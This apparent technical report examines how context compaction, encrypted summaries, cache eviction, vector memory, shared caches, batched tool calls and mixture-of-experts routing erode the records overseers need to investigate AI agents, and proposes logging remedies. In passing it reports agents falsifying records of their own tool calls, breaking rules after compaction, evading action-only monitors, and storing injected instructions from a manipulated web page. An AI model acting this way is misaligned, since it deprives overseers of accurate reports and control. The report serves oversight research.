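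The summaries were much worse at preserving rules, even though the models were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist. In the programming benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet or basing its version on the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a rule that disappears once is unlikely to return. The average number of rules left out per summary also varied greatly by model, from 0.51 for Opus 4.6 to 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

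Scores held up because the agents could reread their own files, which contained nearly everything they needed to finish the task. The rules existed only in the conversation, so a developer that compared benchmark scores before and after introducing compaction would probably not notice that the rules had been lost.

A model that loses a rule doesn't always break it. In Salle's runs, the cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't have caused it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence that losing rules can change behaviour. Chen gave seven models workplace rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something a rule prohibited. The models never broke a rule with the full conversation in view, but did so in 30% of trials after compaction.

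Chen then edited the summaries to test whether the missing rules caused the failures. One model, GLM-5.1, broke the rules in 60% of trials when its summary omitted them and in none when Chen put them back. It also followed them throughout a long conversation without compaction, so length alone doesn't explain the failures.

In trials that swapped models, rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. Across three acting models, agents broke the rules in 7–13% of trials with summaries by GLM-5.1 and in 33–93% with summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each combination had only 15 trials, but the difference is large. An investigator who tested only the acting model could easily blame the wrong component.

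Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules the most, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing private data, by only six. Models have learned many of those general norms in training and don't need them restated. Safety tests that cover only general norms would therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

Estimates of how often summaries lose instructions vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of instructions on average across several methods and three kinds of session. But they made many of their test conversations by joining unrelated ones, about 128 at a time in the chat sessions. It could be reasonable to treat an instruction from the first conversation as no longer applying, even when it covered "the rest of this session". Chen's summaries had unusually tight word limits, and raising the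 limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share of instructions kept from 23% to 88%.

Salle's study of real coding sessions gives a better idea of ordinary use. Across 44 sessions, the next summary kept 81% of 269 user instructions. It lost only 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what not to do or touch, which are the kinds an overseer cares about most. The sample is small and AI models did the classification, but the difference between the categories is wide.

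### Summaries that customers can't read

OpenAI also offers compaction on its servers, but returns an encrypted item that the customer's software sends back with later requests. The documentation calls this item "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". To make later requests smaller and faster, customers may leave out everything that came before the latest encrypted item.

If a developer gives the model a new tool during a conversation, automatic compaction also saves the tool's description inside the encrypted item. The model can then call that tool even though no readable part of the current request mentions it.

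The item may well contain ordinary text, since OpenAI also refers to the model producing a "summary". If so, OpenAI could decrypt it for an investigator, and the obstacle would be getting access to it. If it contains vectors, even OpenAI might not be able to interpret them. Customers can't tell from the item itself whether it contains text or vectors. Customers who don't want OpenAI to store their data can keep the item themselves, but they can't read it, and OpenAI presumably has the key but no copy to decrypt.

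Customers can still archive the original messages, which show everything the model had seen before compaction but not what the compacted item kept. They can also test the item indirectly by questioning the model. One of OpenAI's code examples compacts a conversation about a trip to Kyoto, then asks the model which city the trip is to. An investigator could likewise ask which instructions still applied. This works only if the same model is available, and a wrong answer might mean either that the item had lost the instruction or that the model had failed to use it.

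Encrypted items can also appear in independent tests. Evaluation software from UK AISI lets testers use a provider's compaction, which converts the conversation into a provider-specific representation. For a complete record, testers would need to save the conversation separately.

### Dropping entries from the KV cache

The serving software can also save memory by shrinking the KV cache without changing the text. One approach is to store each number less precisely. Using half a byte per number instead of two bytes would reduce the 33 GB cache to about 8 GB, and every token would remain available in a rougher form.

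Another approach, called eviction, deletes the entries for some tokens. The software may keep entries for the tokens that have received the most attention so far, for the first few tokens and the most recent ones, or for those that seem most relevant to the end of the prompt. A token's entries may be deleted in some layers and heads but kept in others, so an investigator checking whether the model still had an instruction may get only a partial answer.

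Evicted text can also continue to influence the model. The vectors for later tokens depend on the tokens that were visible when the model computed them, so if the software evicts an instruction after the model has processed the next page, traces of the instruction may remain in that page's vectors. To reproduce this state, an investigator would have to repeat the evictions in the original order. Deleting the evicted tokens from the text and rerunning the model would produce a different cache.

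Chen noted that earlier research on eviction aimed to preserve accuracy or speed and had not measured whether rules were retained. The results for summaries are a good reason to test this. An eviction method based on past attention could remove a rule that the user states only once, because the rule may attract little attention until a relevant request arrives.

Deleted text can also stay in the cache by mistake. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of agents that abandoned one line of work and returned to an earlier point. The harness deleted the abandoned text from the conversation, but the server kept the cache entries for that text. Across seven families of open-weight models, these leftover entries changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in services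 that keep a session's cache between turns. An investigator who relied on the logged request would not see the text that had influenced the decision.

### Memory in vectors and changing weights

Some experimental models learn while they are in use. Titans, a design from Google researchers, has a small neural network that serves as long-term memory. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, and then adjusts the memory network M so that it returns something closer to v when given k. Leaving out a momentum term that smooths the changes, the update is

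Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇‖Mₜ₋₁(kₜ) − vₜ‖².

The last term changes the memory most when the memory predicts v badly, so surprising information has a larger effect. θ controls the size of this change, and α controls how quickly old information fades. To recall something, the model gives the network another vector and uses its output.

End-to-end test-time training applies the same idea to part of the main model. The model's attention covers only recent text. As the model reads, it updates some of its weights by training on next-token prediction. Older text then affects later answers only through those updates.

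Such a memory can take less storage than a cache. If the updates affect a billion weights at two bytes each, a snapshot takes 2 GB, no matter how much the model has read. In principle, an investigator could instead rebuild the memory from the starting weights and every input in order. But neither method makes the memory readable, since one fact may be spread over many weights that also store other facts. Investigators can ask the model questions or train probes, but they can't search the memory for a name or an instruction.

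Rebuilding also becomes much harder if the memory lasts beyond one session. Rebuilding the memory of an agent that has worked for a company for a year would require a year of inputs, and the company may have deleted some of them for privacy reasons. If several users share the memory, explaining what the agent did for one user may require another user's private data.

Weights that change during use also affect testing before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that a government institute now tests a fixed model, so its results remain valid until the next update. If a model learns from use, every customer could soon have a different version. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues make a similar criticism of current evaluations and extend it to memory features, which are already widely used. What an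 agent has stored can change its behaviour even if its weights stay the same.

When memory is stored as text, an evaluator can at least read what has changed. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues treat the move from text to vector memory or continually changing weights as one way oversight could weaken. Taylor's summary recommends keeping memory in text where possible, and keeping logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour.

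### Agents that share a cache

Agents usually communicate by writing messages. In cache-to-cache communication, one agent instead passes its cache of keys and values directly to another. The second agent can use the cache as it is if both run the same model. Otherwise, a small trained network converts the cache into a form the second model can use. In some latent multi-agent systems, the agents also reason in hidden states before passing on their caches, and only the last agent writes text.

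Sending the cache saves time mainly because the agent does not have to write a message. At 100 tokens per second, a 2,000-token message takes 20 seconds to write. In the 80-layer model, the cache for 2,000 tokens is about 655 MB. A 50 GB/s link inside a data centre can transfer that in about 13 milliseconds, while an ordinary 1-gigabit connection takes more than five seconds. The method is therefore most attractive when one company runs all the agents in the same place. It may also improve accuracy, because the cache can carry details that a written message would leave out.

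How much evidence is lost depends on where the cache came from. If the first agent computed it from ordinary text, an investigator with that text and the weights can recompute it and see what the second agent received, but not which parts the first agent would have chosen to mention. If the cache came from latent reasoning, there may be no text from which to recompute it.

UK AISI lists communication between agents as one of four places where overseers can look for problems. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' text messages helped investigators discover that their first set of transcripts was incomplete. A record of cache transfers would have shown which agents were in contact, but not what they told each other.

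### Is text memory much better?

One objection is that text memory is already poor evidence. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which agents merged old memories into new ones. In 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, a claim survived but lost the limits its source had placed on its use. They also cite a case in which a web agent saved hidden instructions from a manipulated product page to memory and later recalled them on other websites.

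These failures are serious, but researchers could identify them by comparing the stored text with its source. In the first study, labelling each saved memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. It is hard to see how anyone could compare a vector memory with its source in the same way. Still, investigators shouldn't accept a stored memory as true just because they can read it.

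A model may also fail to follow an instruction that is in its context. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction to wait in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. A complete record of the context shows what information the model could have used, but investigators need other evidence to work out why it acted.

Compaction can help overseers by giving them a shorter record when there is more text than they can read themselves, as there was for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. But an agent writes its summary to continue its task, and often leaves out the instructions about what not to do. An overseer who read only the summary might never learn that a later action broke a rule.

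The agent may also have misreported its work, as some agents in that attack did, and its summary could easily repeat the false account. Overseers can use summaries to navigate a transcript, as long as they can check the summaries against the original. They could also ask a different model to summarise the original for oversight and list every rule and every departure from it.

### Cheap ways to keep the evidence

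The simplest remedy is to save the original context before each compaction. Shah and Kathrotia propose adding a short record that lists which constraints and identifiers survived. The record also contains a pointer to the full transcript and a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. In their prototype, a compaction record took up 530 bytes on average and typically took 82 microseconds to produce. A thousand records would take up about half a megabyte, plus storage for the transcripts, while a thousand screenshots can take up gigabytes.

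Shah and Kathrotia put deliberate faults into 120 simulated runs and tried to trace each one to the step that caused it. They found the right step in 16.7% of runs using only a log of tool calls, and in 98.3% using their full records. When they removed the comparisons of text before and after each rewrite from the full records, the figure fell to 83.3%. The researchers chose both the faults and the records, so real incidents would be harder to trace. Even so, the experiment shows that a tool log is little help in tracing a fault in the agent's memory.

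Simple software can check whether a file name or account number survived. Checking a paraphrased instruction requires another model, which can make mistakes. Keeping important instructions out of the summary process would be safer. Chen did this by copying them back into the context after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the instructions and preserved more than 90% of them. When they only prompted the summariser to be more careful, it kept fewer than 40% in the chat sessions. A protected list would also give investigators a record of which instructions the agent still had at each point.

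Users could see more of this as it happens. *Session Compaction*, benbrandt's proposal for the Agent Client Protocol (a standard for connecting coding agents to other software), suggests that agents report when each compaction starts and ends. Agents could also show the user the summary they kept.

The other designs need different records:

| Design | What an ordinary log may miss | What to save |
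|---|---|---|
| Text summary | Which instructions the summary left out | The original text, the summary and the time of the change |
| Encrypted summary | What the model kept | The original text, the encrypted item and a readable copy held by the provider |
| Cache eviction | Which tokens the model could still consult | Which entries the software removed, and when |
| Vector memory or changing weights | Older inputs that still affect the model | Regular snapshots, the starting weights and every input in order |
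| Shared cache | What one agent passed to another | The sender's text, if any, and a record of each transfer |

Recording evictions takes little storage. A session of 100,000 tokens in the 80-layer model has 80 × 8 × 100,000 = 64 million key-value pairs. Recording when the software removed each pair would take at most 256 MB at four bytes per pair, less than 1% of the size of the cache. If the software removed a token from every layer and head at once, the record would need only 400 KB, about as much as the text. Customers who use a commercial service can't make this record themselves. When the provider hides the cache, Shah and Kathrotia have the harness record that the cache's state is unknown.

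Snapshots of an agent's memory can help investigators even when nobody can read the memory. Suppose an agent starts leaking confidential files during 1,000 sessions, and the operator has saved its memory after each one. An investigator could restore the middle snapshot, test for the leaking, and then search the earlier or later half in the same way, depending on the result. If the leaking persisted once it began, about ten tests would find the session where it started, and the investigator could then read that session's inputs.

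## Batched tool calls and what the action log keeps

The action log records an agent's tool calls. It doesn't depend on what the model writes in its reasoning or keeps in its memory, so overseers turn to it when other evidence fails. But one log entry can cover a single database lookup or a program that makes hundreds of them, and recent agent designs use such programs more often.

### From single calls to whole programs

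In the basic agent loop, the model reads the result of each tool call before requesting the next. Each log entry holds one call and its result, and the reasoning before it often explains why the model made the call.

With parallel calls, the model requests several calls in one turn. The harness can run them at the same time and return the results together. The log can still have an entry for each call, but the model can write reasoning only between batches.

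A model can also write a program that calls its tools. Cloudflare, a company that runs network services for websites, introduced this approach as Code Mode in September 2025. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai gave an agent a single tool that runs code. The code calls the agent's other tools as functions, and the model reads only what the code prints. Varda and Pai argued that models have seen far more real code than tool calls, and that passing every result through the model just to copy it into the next call wastes time and tokens.

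Anthropic described the same idea in November 2025 and turned it into a product feature. *Programmatic tool calling* explains that Claude writes a Python script that runs in an isolated container. Each time the script calls one of the customer's tools, it pauses while the customer's software runs the tool and sends back the result. The result goes to the script, not into Claude's context.

Cloudflare went further in 2026. In a later post, also called *Code Mode*, Carey presented a server that gives agents access to all of Cloudflare's more than 2,500 operations through two tools. One searches the list of operations, and the other runs code that uses them. Both run on Cloudflare's side, so the customer's agent needs no sandbox of its own. Other companies can copy the pattern with any model, and *Implementing programmatic tool calling on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes three ways to do so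 on Amazon's cloud.

### What the makers say it saves

The largest published savings come mostly from shortening the tool descriptions. Carey's server takes up about 1,000 tokens of the model's context, while describing every operation as a separate tool would take 1.17 million. In Anthropic's example, an agent that loads only the descriptions it needs uses 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000. A developer can get much of this saving without batching calls, by letting the agent search for relevant tools and then call them one at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already uses such a search, according to Carey.

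Keeping results out of the model's context, which is the part that matters for oversight, saves less. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic found that programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. In ordinary customer traffic, it typically saved 20–40% on requests that offered Claude 10 to 49 tools. On two web research benchmarks, adding it to basic search tools improved performance by an average of 11% and cut input tokens by 24%.

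Programmatic tool calling doesn't help with some tasks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies, each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence. Programmatic calling left scores unchanged and cost about 8% more, so a developer with this kind of workload has no reason to accept a coarser log.

Neither company reports the time saved in seconds. Anthropic says its 98.7% reduction saves both time and money, but the tools take just as long to run. The time saving comes from running the model less often, so it depends on how many calls the script replaces.

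### One task in three designs

Suppose a company asks an agent to check 200 customer records and mark an account inactive if the customer has ordered nothing for two years. Twelve accounts qualify. One of these accounts has a note saying the customer is in a legal dispute and nobody should change the record. Each record is about 500 tokens, so all 200 come to about 100,000 tokens.

Every design makes 200 lookups and 12 changes, for a total of 212 calls. The parallel version below makes up to 20 calls at a time, and the script prints only the numbers of the accounts it changed.

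| | One call at a time | Parallel calls | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model turns, including the final answer | 213 | 12 | 2 |
| What the model saw | Every record, one by one | Every record, 20 at a time | Twelve account numbers |
| What a monitor of the model's text saw | Every call and result, with any reasoning in between | Every call and result, with any reasoning between batches | The script, its output and any reasoning before and after |
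| When a person could stop it | Before any call | Before any batch | Before the script starts, or at a call if other software holds it |
| What the log holds | 212 calls and results in order | 212 calls and results in 11 groups | The script and its output, or all 212 calls if other software records them |

If each model turn takes five seconds, then excluding the time the tools take, the model needs about 18 minutes to make the calls one at a time, one minute to make them in parallel, and ten seconds to make them with a script. The time saved gives a company a clear reason to choose the script.

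### Results that no reasoning discusses

A model that reads the records one at a time will probably notice the note about the legal dispute, and may write that it is leaving the account unchanged. If it changes the account anyway, an investigator can see that the note was in its context. When the model reads 20 records at a time, it still receives the note but is less likely to comment on it.

The script reads the record too, but it checks only the date of the last order. The note never reaches the model, so it can't appear in the model's reasoning. An investigator can establish that the script didn't check the note, but not whether the model would have followed it.

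A detailed log can even mislead an investigator. Under Anthropic's design, the customer's software sends the conversation back with each new tool result, so a log of those requests contains records that Claude never read. An investigator who found the note there could easily conclude that Claude had ignored it. The investigator can avoid this mistake by checking a field that Anthropic attaches to every call, which shows whether Claude made the call directly or a script did.

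A script can also fail without recording which changes it made. If it stops after seven of the 12 changes, its output might contain only an error message. The model would have to look up the accounts again to find out which ones had changed, and so would an investigator who had only the script and its output.

### Approving a batch instead of a step

Many companies want a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. When the agent makes one call at a time, the approver sees the account and the proposed change. When it sends 12 calls in a parallel batch, the approver sees all 12 proposed changes together and can reject one of them if the harness allows it.

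A person who approves a script approves a rule for changing accounts before anyone knows which accounts it will change. If the script used the wrong date field, it might mark 150 accounts inactive, and the approval would cover all of them. With Carey's server, the user gives permission even earlier, by choosing the agent's permissions when connecting it to Cloudflare. The agent can then run any code that stays within those permissions.

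Anthropic's design lets the customer's software hold each call for approval, but the script waits only about four minutes for a result. The call then fails with a timeout error, and Claude typically tries it again. If the approver had meanwhile allowed the original call, the tool could run twice, which is harmless for marking an account inactive but not for issuing a refund. The approver also can't use the reply to send Claude an instruction, because the reply can contain only tool results. Anthropic lists tools that need a user's response between calls as a weak fit for the feature.

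When people have to approve each step separately, they stop reading carefully. At ten seconds each, 212 approvals would take about 35 minutes, and few people would give the last one as much attention as the first. Asking for approval only for the 12 changes would be more useful.

Developers can arrange this by dividing the work between scripts and direct tool calls. Anthropic lets them mark each tool for Claude to call directly, from code, or both. In the example, a script could do the 200 lookups and return the 12 matching records in full, using about 6,000 tokens instead of 100,000. Claude would then read the note about the dispute before requesting any changes, and a person could approve each change separately. The whole task would take 14 model turns instead of 213. However, the setting only guides Claude, so the customer's software should also reject any change that comes from a script.

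### Lost order

Parallel calls may finish in a different order from the order the model wrote them in. Usually this doesn't matter. But suppose two of the 12 accounts belong to the same company, and marking either one inactive moves its remaining credit to the other. The final balances then depend on which change happened first. A log that lists the calls in the order the model wrote them could show the wrong sequence.

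Recording when each call started and finished helps establish the order of changes, but if two calls overlapped, only the database's own record can show which change took effect first. Some harnesses also start likely calls before the model requests them, which makes the order even harder to interpret.

Parallel calls do give investigators one advantage, because the model writes every call in a batch before it sees any of the results. The result of one call therefore can't have influenced another call in the same batch, whereas in a sequential run, anything the model read earlier might have influenced what it did next. To rule out influence between calls in this way, an investigator needs a log that records which calls belonged to the same batch.

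### Unclear attribution

An agent may divide a task among sub-agents, which are further copies of a model, each with its own instructions and context. In the example, a main agent could give 50 records to each of four sub-agents. If all four use the same login, the company's database records every change under one user.

Knowing which sub-agent made a change may not explain why, because the mistaken rule could have come from the main agent's instructions or from the sub-agent's own script. The log therefore needs to include the message that assigned the work and an identifier that links that message to the calls that followed. Anthropic's field links each call only to the script that made it.

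Saved code can make attribution harder. Anthropic suggests that agents save working code as functions for later tasks. An agent might then run a function written three months earlier in another session, perhaps by a different model and for a different purpose. The log of the later session would show the function's name but not the reasoning behind it. Recording each function's version, the session it came from and the original request would let an investigator find that reasoning, if the company had kept the earlier transcript.

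### The case that code improves the evidence

Scripts also have advantages for oversight. The script in the example might be ten lines long, while the transcript of the one-call-at-a-time version would exceed 100,000 tokens. A reviewer can read the script before it changes anything and see which accounts it would select. mbgsec's *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a comment on Anthropic's post, proposes reviewing tools written by a model before they run. Agents could then use approved tools freely within set limits. The review would take time, but a company would review each tool only once.

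A script also follows its stated rule more reliably than a model does. Models sometimes make mistakes when they copy long documents or complicated data between calls, and code doesn't. An investigator may be unable to replay the reasoning that produced the script, but can run the script again on saved copies of the records and get the same result, even if the developer has since withdrawn the model that wrote it.

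A sandbox can record tool calls more accurately than the model reports them. In Varda and Pai's design, the code can't reach the internet and can act only through the tools the developer has connected. Every call passes through a supervising program that holds the access keys. A log kept there would include every call, and the model couldn't alter it. This is a considerable advantage over relying on the model's own account, because the Hugging Face investigators found agents that had falsified records of their own tool calls.

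Keeping data out of the model's context can also make the system safer. A script can copy a customer's private details from one database to another without the model seeing them, and a malicious instruction hidden in a record can't mislead a model that never reads it. The script could still be vulnerable if it ran text from a record as code, and Anthropic warns developers to check for this.

These arguments are strong for short scripts with simple rules, but weaker when an agent writes thousands of scripts or when a script's behavior depends heavily on data the reviewer hasn't seen. A developer can reduce that uncertainty with a trial run that lists the intended changes without making them. Code also doesn't show whether the model ignored notes about legal disputes out of carelessness or to avoid finding a reason to stop. Even a complete action log has limits, since UK AISI findings reported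 by 凤凰网科技 show that newer models evade action-only monitors more often than earlier models did.

### Where the log sits

How much evidence a script removes therefore depends mainly on where the calls are recorded. With Anthropic's feature, the customer's software runs each tool and can log every call and result. In the 2025 version of Code Mode, the supervising program can also log them. In both cases, a company that saves only the model's conversation could lose detail that it could easily have kept.

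In the 2026 version of Code Mode, the customer's harness sends code to Cloudflare and receives the output, while the individual operations run on Cloudflare's servers. An investigator would need Cloudflare's records as well as the customer's to see those operations. In Carey's example, an agent found and checked a website's protections against attack in four tool calls, one of which included two of the planned operations. The gap between logged calls and actual operations could be far wider in a larger task.

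Companies also need to save the evidence promptly. Anthropic keeps data from its containers for up to 30 days. Cloudflare's system creates a new sandbox for each piece of code and discards it afterwards. Outsiders took months to uncover the attack on RubyGems, and by then files left in either system would have been gone.

A full log would be a second copy of 200 people's personal data, which the company would have to protect and might have to delete on request. Storage is a smaller obstacle, since the text of all 200 records takes up only about 400 KB. As a compromise, the company could log each record's number and version, along with a hash of what the script read. If the database keeps old versions, an investigator could then check whether the note about the dispute was in the record when the script read it.

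### Tracing standards

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is a span, which covers one operation from start to end. Spans can contain other spans, so a trace of the example could show the script as one span and each of its 212 tool calls as a span inside it.

A trace can comply fully with OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents and still not show what the agent read. In an April 2026 version of *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a span for running an agent must include the operation type and the AI provider. It must also include identifiers for the agent and the conversation when they are available. The system instructions and the messages sent to the model are optional, and software leaves them out unless someone turns them on, which protects private data.

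Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post from the software company TrueFoundry, that spans for tool calls appear only if the agent's software creates them. A harness could record a whole script as one operation and leave out the calls inside it. Draft conventions also cover passing a trace's identifier to outside tools, which would help investigators connect records held by different companies.

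All of these conventions were still in development in late 2026. The project moved them to a separate repository in June, and by 21 August it had made no official release from there, according to Wang. Companies can already adopt them, but the field names may change, and no one is required to use them.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The main legal duty is in *Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on the market, and monitor how it operates in use. Most office agents fall outside this duty. An agent that marks inactive accounts would probably not count as high-risk, but one that assesses people's creditworthiness generally would.

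The article doesn't define how much activity one event covers. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, a provider could argue that a script with 212 calls is a single event. A regulator could reply that the log doesn't help anyone identify risks if it omits the calls that changed people's records.

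These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley reports that an amending law postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit and employment decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

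Technical standards may settle the question before then. In May, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated a draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for comment. It has sections on the concept of an event, levels of traceability, which events to log and how long to keep them. A related international standard had reached its final draft by June, but Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, stressed that neither was finished. Once the EU adopts the European standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Its definition of an event will therefore probably determine whether providers have to log the calls inside a script.

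## Mixture-of-experts routing, replay and interpretability

An investigator who doubts a log can replay the run, but exact replay is difficult with any large model and harder with a mixture of experts (MoE), the most common design for the largest models. Each layer of an MoE contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets a model have many more parameters than it uses for any one token. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Routing also affects white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, but researchers disagree on whether it makes those internals harder to read.

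### How the router chooses

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, set out the steps. Let x be a token's vector when it reaches an MoE layer. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix W to get one score for each expert:

s = xW

It keeps the k experts with the highest scores. Call this set T. The router then turns their scores into weights that add up to 1:

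gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), with i and j in T

Each chosen expert Eᵢ processes x, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the results:

y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x)

Qwen3-30B-A3B does this in each of its 48 layers, choosing 8 of 128 experts every time.

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little. Developers usually prevent this with load balancing, a training penalty for using the experts unevenly (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026, *RouterInterp*).

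Some experts will still receive more tokens than others, and some systems limit how many tokens an expert can take from one batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. In a batch of 1,600 tokens, each of 128 experts would receive 100 on average. If the limit is 125 and other customers happen to send a lot of Java code, an expert that handles Java could fill up before it reaches your token, which would then be processed without that expert. A minute later, the same request might get all eight experts.

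To reproduce that result, an investigator would need the other customers' requests or a log of which experts each token missed. Operators can avoid the problem by letting experts process every token they receive, but the whole batch then has to wait for the busiest expert. Studies of replay often assume, as *Router Drift Control* (2026) does, that no tokens miss an expert.

### How a rounding error changes a word

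Even without capacity limits, a model can give different answers to the same input because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result.

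The order of addition depends on the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip with two processors adding four numbers a, b, c and d for one request. If the request is alone, the chip splits the work and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor takes whole requests and computes ((a + b) + c) + d for each one. Kernels, the programs that do these calculations, switch methods this way to keep the chip busy. Batch size depends on traffic, so one customer's answer can depend on how many others are using the service.

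In a dense model, where every token uses all the parameters, these errors usually stay tiny. They matter when the two most probable next tokens are almost tied. A router adds many more places where a near-tie can occur. Suppose it chooses two experts, and the top three scores are 2.000, 1.501 and 1.500. The second expert gets 38% of the weight in the layer's output. If a rounding error raises the third score by 0.002, the third expert replaces the second and gets that 38% instead.

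The effect is normally smaller in a model that uses eight experts for each token. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the lowest-ranked of the eight gets 7.4% of the weight on average. But the altered vector passes through all the later layers, where it can change which experts other routers choose and can eventually change the next token. A different token then affects everything the model writes afterwards.

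### Eighty answers to one question

In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a larger MoE model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature to zero, so the software always picked the most probable token. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the model still produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time.

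All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The experiment had no dense model for comparison, so it can't show how many of the 80 answers were due to routing. Ma and colleagues provide better evidence. They generated answers to 2,048 maths problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang, a program for serving models, and then ran the same text through Megatron, a program for training them. About 10% of the routers chose different experts the second time, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

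They also measured the KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart they are. It was 0.00154 for the MoE model and 0.00064 for a dense model, Qwen3-8B. Making Megatron use the experts that SGLang had chosen reduced the MoE figure to 0.00075, so switched experts accounted for nearly 90% of the gap in KL divergence between the two models. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two between the programs also became about ten times rarer, roughly as rare as in the dense model.

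Results probably differ more between two programs than between two runs of the same program, so these figures don't measure how often a server would fail to reproduce its own results. They do suggest that routing more than doubles a discrepancy that also occurs in dense models.

### The price of exact repetition

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't switch to the fastest method for each batch. When Thinking Machines Lab tested them on the dense Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds, or 42 after it improved one of the kernels, compared with 26 seconds for ordinary kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a smaller average slowdown of 34%. Other tests have found much larger slowdowns. Zhao and colleagues measured one step of text generation for 32 requests at 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels and 88.4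 with batch-invariant ones.

Batching requests that need exactly reproducible output with requests that don't can also slow a server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request of the first kind forced its whole batch to use slower kernels, and the server's throughput fell by 56%. An operator could avoid this by running such requests on separate servers.

Zhao and colleagues found a faster method. Most ordinary kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system processes each prompt alone, then fills every batch up to a fixed size with dummy entries while it generates the answer. This reduced the step from 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6. In tests on three large MoE models, including Qwen3-235B, the outputs were identical every time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's report on its latest large MoE models, describes batch-invariant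 kernels with very little loss of speed. The slowdown therefore seems to depend mostly on how much engineering a developer puts in.

Anyone who runs an open model can already make it repeat its outputs exactly. *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for the serving program vLLM, still calls this feature a beta but lists successful tests on MoE models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. According to vLLM, the feature once required recent NVIDIA chips but now also works on some older ones and on chips from AMD and Intel. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that also works at temperatures above zero, because the software can repeat its random choices from a saved number called a seed. Both features are off by default and are set on the server, so a customer of a commercial service can't turn them on.

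Exact repetition also requires more than the right kernels. The method of Zhao and colleagues guarantees it only with the same weights, type of chip, software version and number format, and with the model split across the same number of chips. A year after an incident, an investigator may find that the operator has changed several of these. *IsoMoE* (2026) describes research that makes different hardware produce identical results, partly to help auditors, but operators can't yet rely on this for every model.

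The operator also has to turn the feature on before the incident. Turning it on afterwards makes new runs match each other, but not necessarily the original run.

### Logging the router's choices

A developer can remove most of routing's contribution to the problem by recording which experts each token used. Developers of MoE models already do this to keep reinforcement learning stable, not for oversight. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's answers and another updates the weights. If the second program picks different experts, it adjusts parts of the model that had no role in the answer, and training can collapse. In one of Ma's experiments, training with a standard method collapsed after 120 steps.

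Ma and colleagues prevented such failures by recording which experts the model chose during generation and reusing those choices during training, which slowed the process by only 3.45%. The software can store the choices with the KV cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them each time an agent calls a tool.

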